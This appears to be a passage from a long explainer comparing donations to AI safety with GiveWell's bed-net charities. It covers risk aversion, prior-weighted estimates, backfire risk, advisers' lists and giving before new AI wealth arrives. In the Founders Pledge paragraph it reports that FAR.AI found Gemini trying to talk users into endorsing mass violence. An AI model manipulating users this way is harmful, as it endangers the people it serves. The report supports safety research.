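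Pooling reduces risk less for AI safety donations, because they all depend on the same few facts, such as whether advanced AI turns out to be dangerous and whether developers adopt the solutions that researchers find. If the whole field has only a small chance of changing the outcome, adding donors won't make success likely. A cautious donor can still spread money across charities whose successes are independent. For example, splitting money between two such charities that each have a 50% chance of working gives a 75% chance of achieving something. Lara Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* defends splitting for this kind of reason.

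Risk aversion about how the world turns out doesn't always favor preventing extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that a long future full of suffering would be worse than no future. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, with extinction at 0. Survival has an expected value of +20. But if a risk-averse person gives the good future a weight of only 36% and the bad one 64%, the value of survival falls to −28, and extinction looks better. Few people would accept that conclusion. The argument is mainly a problem for longtermists, because it depends on how the distant future might go. A donor who wants to protect people alive today can mostly ignore it.

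### Taking estimates literally

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors shouldn't take expected value estimates literally, even when the estimates are unbiased. If an estimate is weak evidence, it should move donors only a little from their prior, which is what they believed before seeing it. In the simplest case, the new belief is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation, or SD).

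An invented example shows how much this can matter. A skeptical donor compares an AI safety charity with GiveWell on a scale of powers of ten, where 0 means equally good, 1 means ten times better and 3 means a thousand times better. The donor starts at 0 with an SD of 0.5, so is about 95% sure that the charity is between a tenth as good and ten times as good. The donor then sees an estimate of 3 with an SD of 1.5. Weighting each by 1/SD² gives the prior a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and the estimate a weight of 1/2.25 ≈ 0.44, or 10% of the total. The donor's updated estimate is 0.3, which means the charity is only about twice as good as GiveWell.

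A donor with a less confident prior gets a very different answer from the same estimate:

| | Prior SD 0.5 | Prior SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the estimate | 10% | 50% |
| Median after seeing it | 2 times GiveWell | 32 times |
| Mean after seeing it | 3.6 times | about 620 times |
| Mean before seeing it | 1.9 times | about 390 times |

The dispute is therefore about which prior to use. A skeptic can argue that charities rarely beat GiveWell's by much, and that spectacular estimates usually shrink when someone checks them. A supporter can reply that the record of health charities is a poor guide to a field where everyone's life is at stake. But the bottom row shows a problem with the supporter's position. With the wide prior, the mean is already 390 times GiveWell before anyone has estimated anything, because a small chance of an enormous multiple dominates it. A donor who maximizes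 expected value would follow that mean, even though most of it comes from the donor's own uncertainty.

Karnofsky's argument also explains why GiveWell cares so much about good evidence. Suppose trials support an estimate that a health program is 3 times as good as the benchmark, with an SD of only 0.2. The skeptical donor's median for the program is then 2.6 times the benchmark, which is higher than their median for the AI charity, despite that charity's initial estimate of 1,000 times. The AI charity still has the higher mean, at 3.6 times the benchmark compared with 2.8 for the health program.

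A bigger claim can justify a lower final estimate if its margin of error grows with it. With the same skeptical prior, an estimate of "10 times better, give or take a factor of 10" moves the median to 1.6 times GiveWell, while "1,000 times better, give or take a factor of 1,000" moves it to only 1.2 times.

AI safety could still be a good use of money, and Karnofsky went on to fund it at Open Philanthropy, but a donor can't just take the multiple from a calculator such as Hazem's. Rethink Priorities' 2026 model includes a cruder version of the same correction. Some of its settings count most simulated outcomes in full but discount the best 2.5%. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that this threshold is a judgment call and that a different one would change the results.

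### When safety work makes things worse

When benefits are measured on a scale of powers of ten, Karnofsky's correction can shrink a benefit but never turn it into a harm. Some people who take AI risk very seriously think harm is the main problem. Not knowing whether a donation does good or harm is called sign uncertainty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, argued in an April 2026 comment on Hazem's post that AI safety work rarely ends up neutral. In his view, useless research does harm by taking up other people's attention, and exaggerated results give people false hope. Dickens, commenting on the same post, called possible harm the biggest thing missing from the calculator. Dickens believes that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell, and worries, with less confidence, that work on today's models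 crowds out more important research on superintelligent AI.

Hazem suggested adding a 10% chance that safety work raises the risk. The arithmetic is simple. If an effect is good with probability g, and the harm is h times as large as the benefit, the expected value is proportional to:

g − (1 − g) × h

The table compares this with a project that has the same chance of doing good and otherwise does nothing:

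| Chance that an effect is good | Value lost if harms are half as large | Value lost if harms are equally large |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 11% |
| 70% | 21% | 43% |
| 55% | 41% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

At Rethink Priorities' default 70% chance that the effect is good rather than harmful, equally large harms cut the expected value by 43%. That would raise the earlier illustrative cost of $4,900 per life for an extra AI safety researcher to about $8,600, well above GiveWell's cost per life. At even odds, the expected value is zero, however high the stakes. But a 43% cut hardly matters to someone who thinks AI safety is 100 times better than nets. Possible harm would change that person's conclusion only if the odds were close to even or the harms were larger than the benefits.

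A project's chance of backfiring could also be linked to the size of the future population in ways that simple models leave out. Rethink Priorities gives the example that projects might be more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly through space. Their expected value could then be massively negative, because the harms would fall on the largest populations.

Donors can reply that the risk of doing harm varies across AI safety work. A technique that makes AI products more useful might speed up development, whereas theoretical work with no commercial use is less likely to. Dickens advised people considering the field to work out why past safety work did harm, and how to avoid repeating it, before adjusting a model's inputs. Donors can ask a charity the same questions, but the answers may be hard to judge because, as Yudkowsky commented, even work that looks harmless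 can be a distraction.

Uncertainty about whether a donation will help or harm counts most heavily against it when the donor is risk averse and cares about the distant future. Rethink Priorities notes that placing even a 1% weight on effects more than 500 years away could lead a highly risk-averse donor to avoid funds with a high enough chance of raising existential risk.

### The long-run effects of bed nets

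Nobody knows the long-run effects of saving lives either. A child who survives malaria may have children and grandchildren, change the local economy and use resources that others would have used. Larger populations might speed up growth and invention, or strain governments and the environment. People who survive also eat meat, so a donor who cares about farmed animals has another harm to consider. GiveWell's cost per life saved leaves out nearly all of these effects.

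Greaves calls this problem cluelessness and separates a mild form from a serious one. Any small act, such as helping someone across the road, changes who meets whom and so which people are born. That might lead to a future tyrant, but it is just as likely to prevent one, so a donor can treat these effects as canceling out. The effects of population growth are harder to dismiss because there are real arguments that it does good and that it does harm. Nobody knows how to weigh these arguments, so calling it 50/50 would be arbitrary.

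Mogensen takes the argument further. Suppose $1 million for bed nets saves 200 lives now, and its long-run effects could reasonably be worth anything from −10,000 to +10,000 lives. The total is then between −9,800 and +10,200 lives. If a donor should prefer one charity to another only when it does better on every reasonable set of probabilities, nets don't clearly beat even an ordinary charity that no one in effective altruism would recommend. Someone who rejects AI safety because its overall effect is unknown may therefore have to reject bed nets too.

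The natural reply is that the 200 lives still count. If a donor has no idea whether the distant effects are good or bad, it seems reasonable to set them aside and act on the effects supported by evidence. Five of the 2026 model's 14 worldviews do this by giving no weight to anything more than 100 years away, and Rethink Priorities gives those five a combined weight of 30%. Critics answer that a donor who cares about all the consequences of a donation can't easily justify ignoring the largest ones.

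Donors who set the distant future aside can still make a case for AI safety based only on people alive now. But the evidence of near-term benefit is stronger for bed nets. Randomized trials show that nets prevent illness and death within a few years, while Yudkowsky and Dickens doubt that safety work helps even over the next few years.

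## Choosing where to give: advisers' recommendations and the donor's own position

Donors who can't settle these questions themselves can ask an adviser. Several advisers publish good lists of charities, but they mostly recommend within a cause and leave the donor to choose between AI safety and global health.

### What advisers recommend

Coefficient Giving, which funds both causes, published its staff's suggestions for individual donors in December 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Alexander Berger, the chief executive, suggested GiveWell, the largest recipient of Berger's own donations. The technical AI safety team suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out complex tasks on their own. METR takes no money from AI companies but has to compete with their salaries. Coefficient warns that staff aren't necessarily naming the best option across all causes, or even within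 their own.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, checks the evaluators and passes on their advice. Its *Donation platform* lists nine top picks for 2026 and offers undecided donors a bundle that splits their money across three cause funds. Within global health, Giving What We Can rates GiveWell the best option it knows of. GiveWell used to let donors choose among its funds according to how much certainty they wanted. *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) now recommends the All Grants Fund to everyone, because GiveWell expects to grant over $1 billion this year and wants the flexibility.

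Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs, recommends four AI groups in *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*: FAR.AI, the Effective Institutions Project, the Institute for Law and AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It also runs a fund for catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling just over $1 million. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is unusually good evidence that safety research can change a developer's behavior, although nobody knows how much the change lowered the risk of extinction.

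Donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety can get private advice. Longview Philanthropy's *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* offers them a call, its best grant ideas and access to its private Frontier AI Fund. Longview looks for projects that the largest funders won't fully cover, or that need money from a particular country or industry. It says a donation that fills one of these gaps can be several times more valuable than another donation from an existing funder. But the service is for people who already accept the case for AI safety, so it doesn't help donors choose between AI safety and bed nets. Smaller donors can use a public fund, which Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes. The private fund's reports go only to its own donors so that it can support confidential or riskier work.

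In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger and grantmaker Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) suggests that donors rely less on lists and fund good people they know personally, especially when the work is hard to explain to a big funder. That could work well for donors with friends in the field, but most donors don't know any AI safety researchers.

### Splitting money between worldviews

Coefficient practices worldview diversification, which means splitting money between moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving it all to the one with the highest estimated value. One outlook might count only people alive now and require strong evidence, while another might give great weight to future generations. Coefficient sets a budget for each outlook and looks for the best grants by that outlook's standards.

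The usual objection to splitting a donation is that it lowers expected value. Suppose a donor with $10,000 thinks AI safety is either ten times as good as bed nets or useless, with equal probability. Giving all the money to nets would save 2 lives. Giving it all to AI safety would save 20 or none, an average of 10. An even split would save 1 life through nets and an average of 5 through AI safety, or 6 in total. That is 4 fewer on average than giving everything to AI safety, but the donor can be confident of saving one life.

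A large funder has a good reason to split its giving between AI safety and global health, because its best AI safety grants run out and the next ones do less good. A donor with $10,000 gives too little to reach that point. Because Coefficient funds both causes, a small donor can also choose one without leaving the other unfunded.

Another reason to split, besides diminishing returns, is to keep one outlook from determining the whole donation. If a donor adds everything up in one unit, the outlook with the largest numbers tends to dominate, even if the donor barely believes it. For example, a 1% chance that 10^24 future people matter outweighs everyone alive today. Critics reply that a donor who distrusts those numbers should correct them, for instance by adjusting toward a skeptical prior, and then give everything to the option that ranks highest.

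### The extra billion dollars for GiveWell

In late 2025 Coefficient committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July it raised that to $1 billion and halved its global health funding bar from 2,000x to 1,000x. At 1,000x, a dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. GiveWell had already cut its own bar from 8x to 6x, and its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the change may allow about $90 million of extra grants this year.

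Coefficient's main reason was that it expects much more money later, both from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) had already reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen about 50% since the end of 2023. Saving a life will cost more once other funders have funded the best opportunities, so it makes sense to spend faster now. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums. Coefficient admits that the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive.

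A secondary reason to spend global health money sooner was that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that poor countries need much less charity. Coefficient's leaders also disagreed about diversification. Berger thought GiveWell's safer grants added a little diversification, while a colleague thought the funding bars already captured the grants' value.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic argued that AI safety, biosecurity and American democracy would all give better returns over ten years. The critic became much less opposed after others replied that Coefficient had far more than $1 billion to give and that Moskovitz was increasing budgets in every category. But the split could still be wrong even if every budget is growing, since the extra $825 million could have gone to AI safety. A better defense is that GiveWell can use large sums quickly, with little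 work for Coefficient's staff, whereas research and policy grants take longer to find.

For small donors, the lower bar makes GiveWell slightly less attractive. A 6x grant does three quarters as much good per dollar as an 8x grant. If the cost of saving the next life rose in proportion, from $5,000 to about $6,700, $1 million of AI safety work would have to reduce extinction risk by 1 in 53 million, instead of 1 in 40 million, to match the same donation to GiveWell. This difference matters little because estimates of how much such work reduces the risk vary by factors of thousands.

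Giving directly to nets doesn't fully avoid the lower bar, because donations to top charities free GiveWell to spend its flexible money on something else, which might be a 6x program (Lewars, 2026, *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*). Lewars, who manages a global health fund and sells advice to large donors, still thinks most donors should carry on as before, and says a charity is never "full" but can always do more at some price. Lewars also sees a reasonable case for moving to other causes now that the biggest funder has so much to spend on this one. GiveWell has promised to tell donors if it ever thinks they have better options.

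### What small donors can do that large ones can't

A dollar can do more good from one donor than from another. Take a retired American couple who like GiveWell and have no interest in AI safety. They can give to political candidates, they have cash now, and their tax rate is low, so they lose little by making gifts they can't deduct. Neither works at an AI company, so an AI watchdog can take their money without a conflict of interest. Some people argue from comparative advantage that this couple should fund AI safety and let others fund GiveWell. They say that gifts from such donors may do ten times as much good as gifts that institutions or AI company staff can make next year.

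The tenfold claim compares AI safety donors with one another. If the couple think an ordinary AI safety donation does 5% as much good as nets, a tenfold advantage raises that to only 50%, and they should stay with GiveWell. If they think it does 20% as much good, the advantage raises that to 200%, and they should switch. The argument would also work for skeptics if somebody else gave more to GiveWell in exchange for their AI safety donations. But trading political donations is illegal, and an enforceable contract for other gifts could also cause legal problems, so the couple would have to trust strangers to reciprocate.

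Small donors have the clearest advantage in political giving. The law caps gifts at $7,000 per candidate in each election cycle, so a hundred ordinary donors can together give a candidate far more than one billionaire can. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give. The midterms are over, so some of the most urgent opportunities of 2026 have gone.

Lobbying groups are the next step up in scale. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000. AI safety research is much better funded. Redwood Research alone received about $36 million from Coefficient. Big funders often avoid lobbying for legal or reputational reasons, which leaves individuals to pay for it.

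This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since technology companies lobby about many things besides AI safety, and Anthropic has given $20 million to an advocacy group. Low spending also doesn't prove that spending more would work. Lobbying is hard for outsiders to judge, and a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue.

Tax also affects the choice for American donors. They can deduct gifts to most charities, which may do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to groups that can lobby freely. A couple who give $10,000 from an income of $150,000, at a 22% tax rate, save about $2,000 by choosing a deductible charity. A lobbying group would have to do about a quarter more good per dollar to make up for the lost deduction. For someone who earns $5 million and gives $1 million, it would have to do about 50% more. Donors who take the standard deduction lose little or nothing by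 giving to a lobbying group. Some advocacy groups are ordinary charities, so a donor can often support advocacy and keep the deduction.

### Giving before the new AI money arrives

Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger says new AI fortunes could produce around $40 billion a year in donations. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that the founders can withdraw their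 pledges and that the sums depend on the share price.

If the money does come, small donors have a reason to give before it arrives. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) imagines a charity that will get $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up 9% of its budget this year but only 1% next year. If each 1% does the same amount of good, giving now is about nine times as valuable, so timing alone could account for most of the claimed tenfold advantage.

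That figure depends on other funders not also giving sooner. If they give $5 million this year instead of $1 million, the advantage falls to about two to one. Large funders are already speeding up. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion in 2026 and that by late summer it had already spent more than twice its 2025 total.

The case for small AI safety donations will probably weaken more than the case for GiveWell once the money arrives. GiveWell is more than doubling its grants this year but has lowered its funding bar by only a quarter. Under Kaufman's assumption, doubling the AI safety budget would halve the value of the next dollar.

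Small donors could remain important to groups that criticize AI companies. A comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* warns that donors whose wealth is tied to AI could bias what the field says and believes, for example about campaigns to pause AI. Independent money would become scarcer if Anthropic shareholders provided most of the field's funding.

### How some donors have decided

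Michael Dickens gives to AI safety although he doubts much AI safety research. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organizes protests and letters to Congress. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He expects this plan to fail but thinks the alternatives are worse. He also thinks policy work is much more neglected than research, and he liked that no grantmaker was funding PauseAI US. His options are limited because, in an earlier tax decision, he put most of his charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay charities but not political groups.

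Dickens also had to decide how fast to spend that account. In *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, he assumes that money stops mattering once AI transforms the world, and he aims to give the same amount every year until then. If the transformation were certain to happen in ten years, he would give 10% a year. Since nobody knows the date, a donor may spend too slowly and have money left when it no longer helps, or spend too quickly and run out early.

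Kaufman and his wife had been giving half their income, but in 2025 they drew on savings to give more sooner, donating 81%, about $142,000. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026) argues that their savings will be useless if AI goes very badly and unnecessary if it goes very well, so saving would help them only if life stays fairly normal. Kaufman puts the chance of that at about 45% by 2028, which is substantial, but the family also has rental income and about $1 million beyond the cost of paying off the house. Few donors could safely do the same. In the comments, he says that they have lately been prioritizing political donations.

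Some people who accept longtermism give to other causes. One donor who had pledged 10% of their income gave only to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many AI safety grants, for a year and a half. In 2022 the donor considered switching to global health and farm animals because billionaires seemed to be covering the long-term future, the donor's career already served it, and it was awkward to tell friends that the best use of charity was helping people in rich countries get machine learning qualifications. Later that year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a large part of the billionaire funding disappeared. Anyone who now plans to leave AI safety to Anthropic's shareholders is also relying on funding that could disappear.

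Short timelines can also favor global health. A biologist in their thirties reasoned that if superintelligence goes badly, nobody will be left to help in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need help, so it is better to give generously to global health now. This is a good argument for giving early, but it applies to AI safety as well. The biologist preferred global health partly because they lacked technical skills, which donors don't need, and partly because they lacked conviction about AI policy, which is a better reason. A commenter objected that AI could also leave billions of people alive but out of work, in which case savings would be valuable later.

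Other donors mix causes. One who gave nearly $120,000 reports sending 55% to GiveWell because of American aid cuts, and most of the rest to science and climate groups (Tremlett 2025, *Where did you donate this year?*).

### $10,000 a year under three sets of beliefs

A donor who gives $10,000 a year, cares about people alive today and maximizes expected value could save 2 lives a year by funding nets, at $5,000 per life. In the earlier illustration, where a researcher-year costs $200,000, AI safety donations cost $9,700 per life saved if the risk of AI killing everyone is 0.38%, and about $740 if the risk is 5%. These AI safety figures don't account for possible harm from the work.

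| The donor believes | Lives saved by AI safety | Better option | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 0.38%, and safety work does no harm | 1 | Nets | A risk above about 0.75%, or counting future people |
| The risk is 5%, and possible harm cuts the expected benefit in half | 7 | AI safety | More than three times as much money in the field, or strong difference-making risk aversion |
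| The risk is 5%, AI is coming soon, and an effect is as likely to be bad as good | 0 | Nets, soon | A project much less likely to backfire |

In the second row, AI safety donations do more than three times as much good as nets. On Kaufman's assumption, the two would do equal good once AI safety funding had grown by the same factor. This donor might therefore make the next few years' AI safety donations now and return to GiveWell if the new money arrives.

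The third donor has the same estimate of the risk as the second but assumes that harms are as large as benefits, and so favors nets over AI safety. If the chance that an effect is good were 60% instead of 50%, AI safety would save more lives than nets. Nobody can judge that chance precisely enough to tell 50% from 60%, so this donor would do better to look for a specific project they trust not to backfire than to keep adjusting the estimate for the whole field.
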